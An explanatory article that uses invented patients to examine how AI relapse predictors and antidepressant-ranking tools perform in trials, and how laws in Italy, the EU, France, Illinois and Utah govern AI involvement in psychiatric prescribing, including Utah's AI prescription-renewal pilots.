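A risk score is useful when it separates people who are likely to relapse from people who are not. How well it does so depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and on how common relapse is among the patients who use it. Sensitivity is the share of people who will relapse that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people who will stay well that it does not flag.

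In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20% will relapse within the year. A tool with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80% would flag 150 of the 200 who will relapse and wrongly flag 160 of the 800 who will stay well.

| | Will relapse | Will stay well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 160 | 310 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 640 | 690 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 310 patients with a flag, 150 (48%) relapse, so a flagged patient is slightly more likely to stay well than to relapse, even though the tool's two percentages seem good. Of the 690 patients without a flag, 50 (about 7%) relapse. In a healthier group where only 10% relapse, the same tool would flag 255 people, of whom only 75 (29%) would relapse.

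A flag would still be useful because it would raise Beth's estimated chance of relapse from one in five to nearly one in two, enough for the psychiatrist to ring her that day. It would be too weak a reason to raise her dose before anyone had spoken to her, because more than half the people in her position would not have relapsed and would be taking extra medication unnecessarily.

The score leaves out much of what Beth needs to know. "Relapse" can mean a bad fortnight at home or four months in hospital. The software can also use only what somebody has recorded. In a British focus group reported by Smith (2026), 16 people with experience of mental health services as patients or carers discussed a program for sorting depression referrals. They were mostly positive about it, but some pointed out that their notes were incomplete or scattered among several services, and one wondered how neatly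 anyone could list the causes of depression. All wanted such a tool to be used only as part of a consultation.

### The risk on the drug and the effect of stopping it

The 20% on Beth's phone is her risk if she carries on as she is. To decide whether to stop the drug, she needs to know how much that risk would change if she did. A tool can estimate the risk very well without providing any information about that change.

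Imagine another patient, Carl, who takes the same drug as Beth and also has a 20% risk. Without the drug, her risk would rise to 40% and his to 22%. The predictor gives them identical scores, so nobody can tell from them that the drug protects Beth a good deal, while Carl is putting up with side effects for very little benefit.

This makes a score easy to misread. People may take a low score to mean that Beth can stop the drug, when the score is low because the drug is working. They may take a high score to mean that she needs more of it, although it could equally mean that the drug is failing and she should try another.

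Software trained to compare patients who stopped treatment with patients who continued will not separate the effect of stopping from whatever led them to stop. Some people stop because they feel well, and others because they are already becoming ill and no longer believe they need treatment. Moncrieff, Crellin and colleagues (2023), in *Antipsychotic dose reduction and discontinuation versus maintenance treatment in people with schizophrenia*, note that long-term studies without randomisation contradict one another. People who did without continuous medication had fewer symptoms and functioned better in some studies but did worse in others.

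Random assignment deals with this problem because chance alone determines who reduces the drug and who stays on it. The best evidence on what would happen if Beth stopped comes from such trials.

### Trials of reducing antipsychotics

Older trials consistently show that continuing an antipsychotic reduces relapse in schizophrenia. In *Does relapse matter?*, Howes, Kapi and Bukala (2025) conclude from more than 90 randomised trials and large observational studies that it roughly halves the risk. For about every three people who stay on the drug, one avoids a relapse they would have had if they had stopped.

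Moncrieff and colleagues questioned the methods behind such figures. Most trials withdrew the drug abruptly, which can cause withdrawal effects that resemble a relapse or bring one on. Few followed patients for more than a year, and there was little consistent evidence on outcomes other than relapse. They designed the RADAR trial to test a slow, supervised reduction. They expected it to improve patients' social functioning and to increase serious relapses by no more than 10 percentage points.

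RADAR enrolled 253 people at 19 NHS trusts in England. Their average age was 46, and all had schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder with repeated episodes. The researchers randomly assigned 126 of them to dose reduction and 127 to maintenance. In the reduction group, psychiatrists lowered the dose every two months on a schedule that the researchers drew up for each patient. Most schedules aimed for zero within 12 to 18 months, though patients could settle for a very low dose instead. The median reduction was 67% at each patient's lowest dose but only 33% after two years, so many patients must have increased their dose again.

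After two years, the reduction and maintenance groups had almost identical scores for social functioning. In the reduction group, 32 people (25%) had relapsed badly enough to enter hospital, compared with 17 (13%) in the maintenance group, a larger difference than the researchers had been prepared to accept. Counting relapses of any severity, 41% of the reduction group and 22% of the maintenance group had relapsed, according to Psychiatry at the Margins' *RADAR Trial*.

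These results apply to a selected group. The researchers screened 4,157 people and excluded, among others, anyone who lacked capacity, was under a legal order to take medication, had been in crisis within the past month or, in a clinician's judgement, would pose a serious risk if the dose were reduced. They needed 372 participants to draw a firm conclusion about severe relapse and recruited far fewer. Patients and psychiatrists knew who was reducing their dose, which may have made some psychiatrists quicker to admit a patient who seemed unsettled. Even so, the near doubling of relapse is consistent with older trials, and gradual tapering did not remove the risk as its advocates had hoped.

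Beth is 27 and has had one episode, so she has more in common with the patients in the trial by Sommer and colleagues. It enrolled 347 people at 26 Dutch centres. Their average age was 28, and they had been free of significant symptoms for three to six months after a first episode. One group cut their dose by at least a quarter and kept reducing it towards zero unless symptoms returned, while the other stayed on treatment. The assigned treatment lasted six months and the follow-up four years.

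The early results favoured staying on the drug. Quality of life was lower in the reduction group at six months, and at one year the odds of relapse were nearly three times as high, though the margin of error ran from barely higher to more than seven times as high. But researchers rated the reduction group's functioning 3.6 points higher at three years and 6.1 points higher at four, on a 100-point scale. Patients' own ratings of their functioning, the trial's main outcome, never differed between the groups.

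The later advantage cannot come from taking less medication, because average doses in the two groups had become similar by the end of the first year. Sommer and colleagues suggest that patients learned from the supervised taper, and that those whose symptoms came back may have accepted the drug more willingly afterwards. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it. About 40% of the maintenance group also tapered, against the protocol, which makes the groups harder to compare. Three people in the reduction group and one in the maintenance group died by suicide. These numbers are too small for a reliable comparison, but they are reason enough not to assume that a taper is harmless.

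Two earlier trials with long follow-up reached opposite results. In a Dutch trial by Wunderink and colleagues with 128 first-episode patients, those who reduced their antipsychotics relapsed more often in the first 18 months than those on maintenance treatment. Five years after that, 40.4% of the reduction group had recovered their functioning, compared with 17.6% of the maintenance group. The review *Helping people to discontinue antipsychotics* adds that by then the two groups no longer differed in their risk of relapse. Chen and colleagues assigned 178 patients to an antipsychotic or a placebo, and ten years later 39% of those who had stopped had a poor outcome, compared with 21% of those who had continued. Sommer and colleagues point out that neither team had registered these long-term outcomes in advance.

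The psychiatrist can therefore tell Beth that reducing her medication will probably raise her risk of relapse over the next year or two, that many people who reduce do not relapse, and that nobody knows which course would leave her better off in five years. Even this requires some guesswork, because RADAR's patients had been ill repeatedly and the Dutch patients had been well for only months, whereas Beth has been well for two years.

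These averages also don't show whether she is more like the imaginary Beth or the imaginary Carl. To estimate how stopping would affect one person, software would have to learn which kinds of patient it harms most, and that takes far more randomised patients than estimating an average does. Trials of 253 and 347 people provide little data for this.

### One forecast and two opposite choices

Suppose the science were better, and a tool could establish that stopping would raise Beth's yearly risk of relapse from 20% to 40%. She might rate the harm of a relapse at 100 and the harm of a year of side effects at 25. Stopping would add 20 percentage points of risk, an expected harm of 0.20 × 100 = 20, and would spare her the side effects she rates at 25. By her own ratings, she would be better off by 5 if she stopped.

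Beth's mother accepts the same forecast and the same score of 25 for side effects, but she scores a relapse at 200. For her, the expected harm from stopping is 0.20 × 200 = 40, which exceeds the 25 from side effects, so she concludes that Beth should stay on the drug. Both women understand the software and have done the arithmetic correctly, yet they reach opposite conclusions from the same forecast, so they cannot settle the decision with the forecast alone.

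The tool's estimate still matters a good deal. With Beth's scores, stopping makes sense as long as it adds less than 25 percentage points to her risk of relapse, because 0.25 × 100 equals the harm she assigns to the side effects. If the estimated risk without the drug were 50% instead of 40%, she would do better to stay on it. Her mother's threshold is 12.5 points, so her mother ought to agree with her about stopping if it would raise the risk only to 30%. Working out these thresholds could help the family more than another argument about whether relapse is terrible.

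The scores depend partly on facts. Howes and colleagues write that new data cast doubt on the common assumption that a relapse leads to worse symptoms, functioning and quality of life in the long run, and possibly to worse job prospects. *The association between relapse and the outcome of schizophrenia*, a secondary analysis of RADAR, compared participants who had relapsed with those who had not on the same four outcomes. The trial did not assign people to relapse, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial itself. It is still relevant to Beth's mother if she scores a relapse at 200 because she believes it would damage her daughter permanently, but it need not change her mind if she is thinking of the weeks of terror last time. Howes and colleagues conclude that the decision depends on individual circumstances.

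Experts have divided over RADAR in much the same way. Psychiatry at the Margins presented the trial as a "reality check" for critics of antipsychotics, because relapse nearly doubled and functioning did not improve. Joanna Moncrieff, who led the trial, accepted the relapse figures but told Psychiatric Times (2024) that most people who reduced their dose had not relapsed and that they were no worse off in functioning or quality of life at the end of the trial. Some of the 26 patients interviewed after reducing their dose valued having fewer side effects, a more normal life or a fuller sense of themselves, according to MIMS's *Antipsychotic dose reduction in recurrent psychosis*. Someone who values these things highly can find the same results encouraging.

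Because Beth has capacity, her scores determine whether she stops. Her mother's 200 may include the mother's own sleepless nights and lost days at work. Those burdens are real, and Beth may well decide to count them, but nobody else can add them to the calculation for her.

### Trials of tools that help choose an antidepressant

Most of the evidence on using AI to guide changes in treatment comes from depression, where doctors choose among many similar drugs and often find the right one by trial and error. The AI tools are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives patient-specific predictions or recommendations to the people making a decision. Few had reached users until recently. In *The Use of AI in Mental Health Services to Support Decision-Making*, Auf, Svedberg and colleagues searched for studies published up to September 2022 and found only 12 in which patients or clinicians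 had tried an AI decision tool in a real or simulated setting.

Two randomised trials have since reported results. One tested PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool from the University of Oxford. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool works, and Gratzer (2026) summarises the trial, which Andrea Cipriani and colleagues published in *JAMA* in March 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) reports the other trial, which tested a Canadian system called Aifred.

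| | PETRUSHKA | Aifred |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 540 patients at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK | 47 clinicians at 9 sites in Canada and the US, with 61 patients in the analysis |
| Comparison group | Usual care | Guideline training and patients' questionnaire results |
| What the clinician saw | Three recommended drugs, with the predicted chance of 30 side effects | A ranking of ten treatments by chance of remission, plus guideline advice |
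| What the patient saw | The same three drugs, compared on the side effects they most wanted to avoid | Their own questionnaire scores |
| Who chose | Patient and clinician together | The clinician, who was free to ignore the ranking, with the patient's consent |
| Main result | 17% stopped the drug within 8 weeks, against 27% | 12 of 42 in remission at the end, against 0 of 19 |

PETRUSHKA's design separates the forecast of a patient's outcome from the estimate of a treatment's effect. Ostinelli and colleagues first used the health records of 187,757 English patients on fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, to predict how a given person would do on that drug. They then used data on about 40,000 participants in 130 randomised trials to estimate how much better or worse the person would do on a different drug. Adding the two gives a prediction for each drug.

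Patient and clinician use the tool together, each on their own screen. The clinician can rule out drugs that would be unsafe, and the patient picks the side effects that matter most. Both then see three options, with dots showing how strongly each is recommended and bars showing its side effects. The program shows a drug's name only after they select it, so they compare the drugs' likely effects before feelings about a brand can influence them.

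About ten more patients in every hundred were still taking their first drug at eight weeks, which is a worthwhile gain. Depression scores were also lower at 24 weeks, averaging 7.1 against 9.2 on a 27-point questionnaire. That finding is less certain because it rests on 129 people in each group, fewer than half of those who entered the trial.

The cause of the benefit is unclear. Patients knew whether they had used the tool, and people may keep taking a drug because they helped to choose it. Cipriani told ConsultantLive, in *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation*, that the trial could not separate the effect of asking about preferences from the rest of the personalisation, and that his team was designing a double-blind trial to do so. The psychiatrist Greg Simon argued in an editorial, which Gratzer quotes, that patient preference appears to offer an important benefit at little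 cost or risk. If he is right, a good conversation with a printed list of side effects might achieve much of what the software did. Cipriani also warned, in an interview with HCPLive (2026), against trusting any tool automatically, because its predictions may fail for people unlike those whose data were used to build it.

The evidence from the Aifred trial is much weaker, although its result looks more dramatic. The trial ended early for lack of money, and the control group had only 19 patients. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of them, or roughly two people, to recover. If two had, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Clinicians with the software also recruited more than twice as many patients as those without, which may mean that they were keener in general. The AI was only one part of the system, which also included regular questionnaires and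 a guideline-based decision tree. Clinicians looked at the AI's predictions at about two-thirds of first visits and hardly ever afterwards, as the design intended, but they kept returning to the guideline advice. The predictions also tended to favour one drug, escitalopram.

Patients in the Aifred trial knew that they were trying a new digital technology but not what the clinicians in each group received. This was sensible in a trial because it prevented patients' expectations from distorting the results. In ordinary care, withholding this information would make it harder for patients to share in the decision, because they cannot question a ranking they don't know exists.

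The University of Oxford's press release *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) calls PETRUSHKA the first mental health prediction tool to prove effective. Benrimoh and colleagues had reported a benefit six months earlier, so the claim holds only if one discounts their trial as too small, which would be reasonable.

Both trials concerned which antidepressant to take. PETRUSHKA's patients joined only after they and their clinician had agreed to start one, so the tool played no part in deciding whether to take medication. In a preprint, *Precision medicine for depression*, Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a question closer to whether to maintain or change treatment. They analysed data from 1,307 American veterans who had not responded to treatment after four weeks, and found four characteristics that separated those with a 40% chance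 of responding by week 12 from those with an 11% chance. Their preliminary tool marks 77% of such patients as candidates for a change of treatment.

The evidence does not fully support that label. An 11% chance of responding is low, but it does not show that another drug would work better. Some of these patients may respond poorly to every treatment, just as Carl's risk would barely change whatever he did with his tablets. Mulsant and colleagues say that the tool needs validation in other patients before anyone tries it in practice.

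### If software did the weighing as well

A defender of AI could accept all of this and reply that only a few more numbers are missing. If Beth's choice depends on how she scores a relapse and a year of side effects, a program could ask her for those scores, combine them with the best causal estimates and compute the answer. It wouldn't get tired or run out of time. It might also keep the psychiatrist's own preference for stronger symptom control out of the calculation.

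PETRUSHKA already does part of this, but its first version gives equal weight to relieving depression, the chance that the patient will stay on the drug, and side effects. Patients' preferences only affect how the weight for side effects is divided among them. A patient can therefore tell the program that she minds weight gain more than nausea, but not that she would put up with almost any side effect to be rid of her depression. Ostinelli and colleagues chose the equal weights as a starting point, and another team could let patients set them, but until then the designers judge what matters most.

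A full calculation for Beth would need an estimate of how stopping would affect her in particular, which the trials cannot yet provide. It would also have to include everything she cares about. PETRUSHKA's developers acknowledge that their analyses left out some side effects that matter to patients, such as emotional blunting, and "feeling slowed down" could be left out of Beth's calculation in the same way. Somebody would have to choose how many years to count and how to treat a small chance of a catastrophe such as suicide. Beth's scores would also have to be reasonably stable. If she gives a relapse 100 on a good day and 130 after a bad night, the added risk of relapse from stopping counts for 20 on the first day and 26 on the second, which is enough to reverse the answer.

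The program would also need a rule about whose scores to use. Averaging Beth's 100 and her mother's 200 gives 150. Stopping would then carry a harm of 30 and a benefit of 25, so the software would recommend that Beth stay on the drug. In this case, averaging would give the mother a veto that neither English law nor ordinary medical ethics allows her over an adult with capacity, even though it looks fair. Using Beth's scores alone avoids this. That choice depends on a view about who has authority over her treatment, which more data about relapse could not supply.

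Suppose developers solved all these problems. The program has good questions, uses only Beth's answers and recommends that she stop treatment. The recommendation frightens her. She may be inconsistent, or she may have just discovered that she minds a relapse more than she thought, and only she can say which. If she does mind it more, the scores were wrong and her fear is the better evidence. The program can point out the conflict and prompt her to answer again, which might help her more than many consultations would.

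Beth can accept a recommendation to stop without anyone else's agreement, though she would be wise to let the psychiatrist plan the taper. If the recommendation is for a different drug, the psychiatrist must also accept it, consider whether anything missing from the data would change it, and be willing to prescribe. Beth's mother only has to accept that the decision is her daughter's, but she may decide how much of the watching and worrying she is prepared to do.

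## Where the law puts the final decision, and Utah's exception

Even if Beth wanted to follow a program's recommendation to stay on her antipsychotic, the program could not prescribe it. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, pharmacists in England may ordinarily supply a prescription-only drug only if an "appropriate practitioner", such as a doctor, has prescribed it, and software does not qualify. Older laws like this one can limit what AI may do even though nobody drafted them with AI in mind. Brown's *No AI Law, No Problem* reports that on 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.ai, under the state's existing medical practice act.

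Newer laws deal with AI directly. Some reserve the final decision for a professional. Others require people to oversee the system, restrict decisions that software makes alone, or give patients the right to know that a clinician is using AI.

### Reserving the decision to a professional

Italy has the plainest rule. Article 7 of its Law 132 of 2025 treats AI in health care as a support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy. Paragraph 5 adds that the decision "is always left to members of the medical profession". A psychiatrist in Rome may consult a program that ranks antidepressants, but the clinic may not let the program choose one. Article 7 settles only whether the doctor or the software decides. Doctors still need the patient's informed consent under Italy's Law 219 of 2017.

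Illinois passed a stricter law for a narrower field. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Section 20 also forbids these professionals to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved. A violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on how professionals use AI do not cover a psychiatrist who consults software about a drug.

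Nevada has a similar law, AB 406 of 2025, which forbids AI systems to provide mental health care and allows human providers to use AI only for administrative work, according to a list by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. A California bill, SB 903, would reserve psychotherapy to licensed professionals much as Illinois does, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Nevada's exception makes it necessary to decide what work is administrative, a question that matters a great deal in neighbouring Utah, where people disagree about whether renewing a prescription qualifies.

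### Requiring people to oversee the system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets rules for how developers design "high-risk" systems, but the Act does not reserve medical decisions to doctors. High-risk systems include medical software that an outside body has to certify. A relapse predictor or a program that ranks drugs would probably count.

The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" the output in a particular case. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training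 and authority. They need not be psychiatrists, and Article 14 does not generally require them to approve each output before it takes effect.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as software that triages emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, and would cover most tools that advise psychiatrists. The Act does not govern Beth's clinic in England, though a company that sells in both markets may well build one version for both.

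### Limiting decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies if the decision affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way, as a refusal to renew medication surely could. The right has exceptions, but for decisions that use health data they are limited to explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case.

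Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if Beth's psychiatrist sees a high relapse score, rings her and then makes a decision. If the psychiatrist approves 80 recommendations in a morning without opening a file, a court might conclude that the software made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice moved in this direction in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to a medical risk score yet.

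In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new provisions that depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". It loosens the rules for many automated decisions but keeps tighter conditions for those based on health data.

### Telling the patient

In France, a health professional who uses a medical device with an algorithm that has learned from large amounts of data must make sure that the patient knows about the device and, where relevant, about the interpretation it produces. The bioethics law of August 2021 introduced this rule as Article L.4001-3 of the public health code. Under the same article, professionals must have access to the patient data the device used and to the results, and the device's designers must make sure that users can understand how it works.

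A French psychiatrist therefore could not ordinarily consult a ranking like Aifred's without the patient's knowledge, as happened for the sake of the trial. But the French article does not give patients the right to have the software turned off. Italy's Article 7 also entitles patients to know that AI is in use, though it is less specific about what they should learn from it.

### What these laws provide for relatives

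| Provision | People it deals with | Mention of the family |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132/2025, article 7 | Patients and doctors | None |
| Illinois, 2025 act | Clients and licensed therapists | None as such, though a "legally authorized representative" can consent to AI in recorded sessions |
| EU AI Act, article 14 | People who oversee the system | None |
| GDPR, article 22 | The person whom the decision affects | None |
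| France, article L.4001-3 | Patients, professionals and designers | None |

Relatives therefore have only the role that the general law gives them. In Italy, Law 219 of 2017 brings them into the care relationship if the patient wishes. But if someone like Beth's mother receives a relapse alert on her phone, none of these provisions gives her a right to an explanation or a way to correct the alert, even though she may have to act on it before anyone else.

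### Who answers for harm

None of these provisions settles who should compensate Beth if a recommendation harms her. Courts would mostly apply the ordinary law on negligence and defective products, and she could sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer.

Suppose her psychiatrist follows a program's advice to halve her dose overnight, and she relapses. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of psychiatrists would have done the same, and whether their reasons were logical. The program's advice would be part of the evidence, but it would not excuse a psychiatrist who had no other reason for the change. The court would apply the same test if the psychiatrist ignored an alert that proved correct. With a tool like the hypothetical one described earlier, slightly more than half of flagged patients stay well, so ignoring one flag after a reassuring phone call could be reasonable.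 That defence would weaken if the tools improved and most psychiatrists came to rely on them.

Either way, Beth would also have to prove that the decision caused her relapse, which would be difficult because people relapse on the full dose too.

In practice, she would usually claim against the NHS trust, which is liable for the negligence of its employees. A trust can also be at fault itself, for example if it buys a program that nobody has tested on patients like Beth or sends alerts to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

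The developer's liability is less certain. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent, but it is unclear whether software on its own is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as an injury, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A separate proposal would have made it easier to sue people and organisations for negligent use of AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

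No court in England, the EU or the United States appears to have published a judgment on whether a psychiatrist was negligent in following or rejecting an AI recommendation. Courts also do not seem to have decided how to divide responsibility when software issues a prescription in the name of a doctor who has not seen it, a situation that could soon arise in Utah.

### How Utah makes an exception

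Utah's government can suspend a state rule for one company to let it try out an AI system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office does this by agreement with the regulator concerned, for up to 12 months at first, with two possible one-year extensions. The state does not endorse the product and can end the agreement at any time, but it cannot set aside federal law. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

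Two of these agreements cover psychiatric drugs. Doctronic, a health technology company, began renewing prescriptions with AI in January 2026. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, including some antidepressants, and charges patients $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, signed its agreement in mid-March and deals only with psychiatric medication.

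### The agreement with Legion Health

Beth could not use Legion's service even if she moved to Utah, because it excludes antipsychotics. It also excludes lithium, valproate, benzodiazepines, sleeping pills, all controlled substances, and any drug that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring for a safe renewal. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists the drugs the agreement permits. Most are antidepressants, such as fluoxetine, sertraline, venlafaxine and bupropion, but the list also includes buspirone and hydroxyzine, which doctors prescribe for anxiety.

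Nora, an invented patient in Salt Lake City, has taken sertraline for depression for two years and lives with her husband. To qualify, she must be in Utah, be stable on her drug and already have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, she must also not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. A recent dose change would also rule her out.

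Nora opts in, proves her identity and her prescription, and answers questions about her symptoms and side effects. If her answers raise no concern, the program can renew the sertraline at the same dose. It cannot diagnose her, start a new drug, change the dose or switch her to another drug. After a certain number of renewals or a certain time, she has to see a clinician.

The program must pass the case to a person if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects, worsening symptoms, pregnancy, or a mismatch in Nora's identity or prescription. Nora can also ask for a human review at any point, and her pharmacist can send the case to a clinician. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the hand-over as immediate, but according to TechRepublic, the agreement allows up to 24 business hours for an urgent case to reach a clinician's queue. In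 a clinic open eight hours a day, that could mean three working days, and she may then have to wait longer to speak to the clinician. Someone who has just reported suicidal thoughts may need help within minutes, so the service is no substitute for a crisis line.

Human review becomes lighter in stages.

| Requests | When a person reviews them | Agreement needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% |
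| Next 1,000 | Afterwards | More than 99% |
| All later requests | Afterwards, in a random monthly sample and after incidents | No further stage |

In the state's earlier summary, a physician does the first 250 reviews. The reviewer is a "licensed clinician" on the state's later page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, and in TechRepublic's account of the agreement. That term could include a psychiatric nurse practitioner, so a doctor might not check each case.

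### What 98% agreement would prove

To pass, the program may disagree with its reviewers on at most four of the 250 requests in the first stage and nine of 1,000 in the second. These limits are strict but less reassuring than they look, because nearly all requests from such carefully selected patients are likely to deserve approval.

Suppose clinicians would refuse eight of every 1,000 requests. A program that approved everything would agree with them 99.2% of the time and would probably pass both stages, even though it approved every request they would refuse. Legion's program has stops that should prevent this, but nobody could tell from the overall agreement rate whether they work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) handles this better by requiring Doctronic to report agreement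 on approvals and refusals separately.

Rare harm is also hard to detect in a small trial. Even if reviewers found no serious errors in any of the 1,250 requests, the true rate could be as high as about one in 400. That rate may be acceptable for a drug that is easy to restart or stop, but a state would want a better estimate before allowing tens of thousands of renewals.

### Who is liable in Utah

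The agreement protects Legion only from certain action by the state's licensing division over its use of AI to authorise renewals. If a renewal harms Nora, she can still sue. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that every prescription is issued under the licence of a human physician, the "prescriber of record", and that companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

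Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, called for removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for harm from renewals, on the grounds that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment for which doctors face malpractice claims. The office now forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

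A patient would therefore have somebody to sue, which answers one common objection to automated prescribing. It is less clear what the physician would be liable for. After the first stage, the physician may approve renewals only "through the protocol" that governs the program, without seeing them individually. Utah's agreements leave the courts to choose the test, which might be whether the protocol was sound, whether the physician supervised the program properly, or whether a doctor who had read Nora's answers would have refused the renewal.

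### The medical board's request to stop

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service had gone live, and on 20 April 2026 it asked for its immediate suspension. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that each refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a doctor has to look for side effects and new interactions and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, the board argued, patients could spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suited them.

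The state declined the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Doctors would later review renewals soon after they went out, and eventually only a random sample, but Doctronic had to show that each phase was safe before starting the next. The officials also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

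The state's reply was a good reason not to panic in April, but it did not address the board's main concern about what would happen once doctors no longer reviewed every case. An update from about the same time, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic's analyses rated the risk from disagreements between the program and physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though officials thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the board, adds that physicians agreed with the program as often as with one another and that the program tended to be overcautious. These results are encouraging, but they come from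 a period when a physician could catch each mistake before the patient received the drug.

The state removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, from Doctronic's list. It also now requires 250 renewals in each group of drugs before that group can leave the first phase, whereas 250 in total used to be enough. A working group from the medical board meets regularly with the office to discuss new proposals.

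Utah also expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots on 6 October. Nolla, one of the companies in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), may use AI to diagnose mild acne and start treatment with creams and gels, though at first two physicians must approve every prescription. The ban on new drugs in Legion's agreement is therefore specific to psychiatric renewals, and Utah has not adopted it as a general principle.

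Legion had still not begun by early December. Earlier reports had given April as the starting date, and some articles described the service as if it were already running. Constantin (2026) wrote on 2 December, in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, that the company planned to launch by the end of the year. Doctronic's draft agreement starts its term at signature. If Legion's 12 months also run from signature, which was in March, a launch at the end of December would leave little more than two months unless the state granted an extension. Legion has no results so far that could support either side.

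### Whether automated renewals would help patients

The best argument for the service is that patients who run out of an antidepressant because nobody renewed it in time can suffer withdrawal symptoms or relapse. The state adds that most Utah counties have a shortage of mental health professionals, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. It also says that clinicians who spend less time on routine renewals can see more patients with complex problems. The company's president, Arthur MacWaters, wants a refill to be "seamless and nearly instantaneous" when a drug is working well.

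Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, doubts that the service would improve access much. He points out that patients must already be stable and in care to qualify, as Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate* reports. Someone who cannot find a psychiatrist gets nothing from it directly. The state could reply that such a person benefits when Nora no longer takes up an appointment, but that depends on how much time renewals now take and what clinics do with the time they save, and nobody has measured either in this programme. The office acknowledged in its update on Doctronic that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

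The savings are also uncertain. Legion expects to charge about $19 a month, so if Nora renews every 90 days, she would pay about $57 per renewal. That may be cheaper than an appointment for someone without insurance, but many patients can already get a renewal by messaging their clinic.

The *Policy Memorandum* cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from missed medication. The figure covers all kinds of drugs and every reason for not taking them, including cost, side effects and a wish to stop. Faster renewals would help only people who want the drug and cannot get it in time, not someone like Beth, who has her tablets and no longer wants them.

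Kious also objects that the program relies on what patients report about themselves. They may fail to notice a side effect, or give the answers they expect will get them the drug. A psychiatrist on a video call also depends on what Nora says, but can notice that she is talking unusually fast and ask what has changed. Venlafaxine, one of the drugs on Legion's list, can also raise blood pressure without the patient feeling it. A pharmacist could measure it, a point that an article in Drug Topics (2026) made about Doctronic's renewals of blood pressure drugs.

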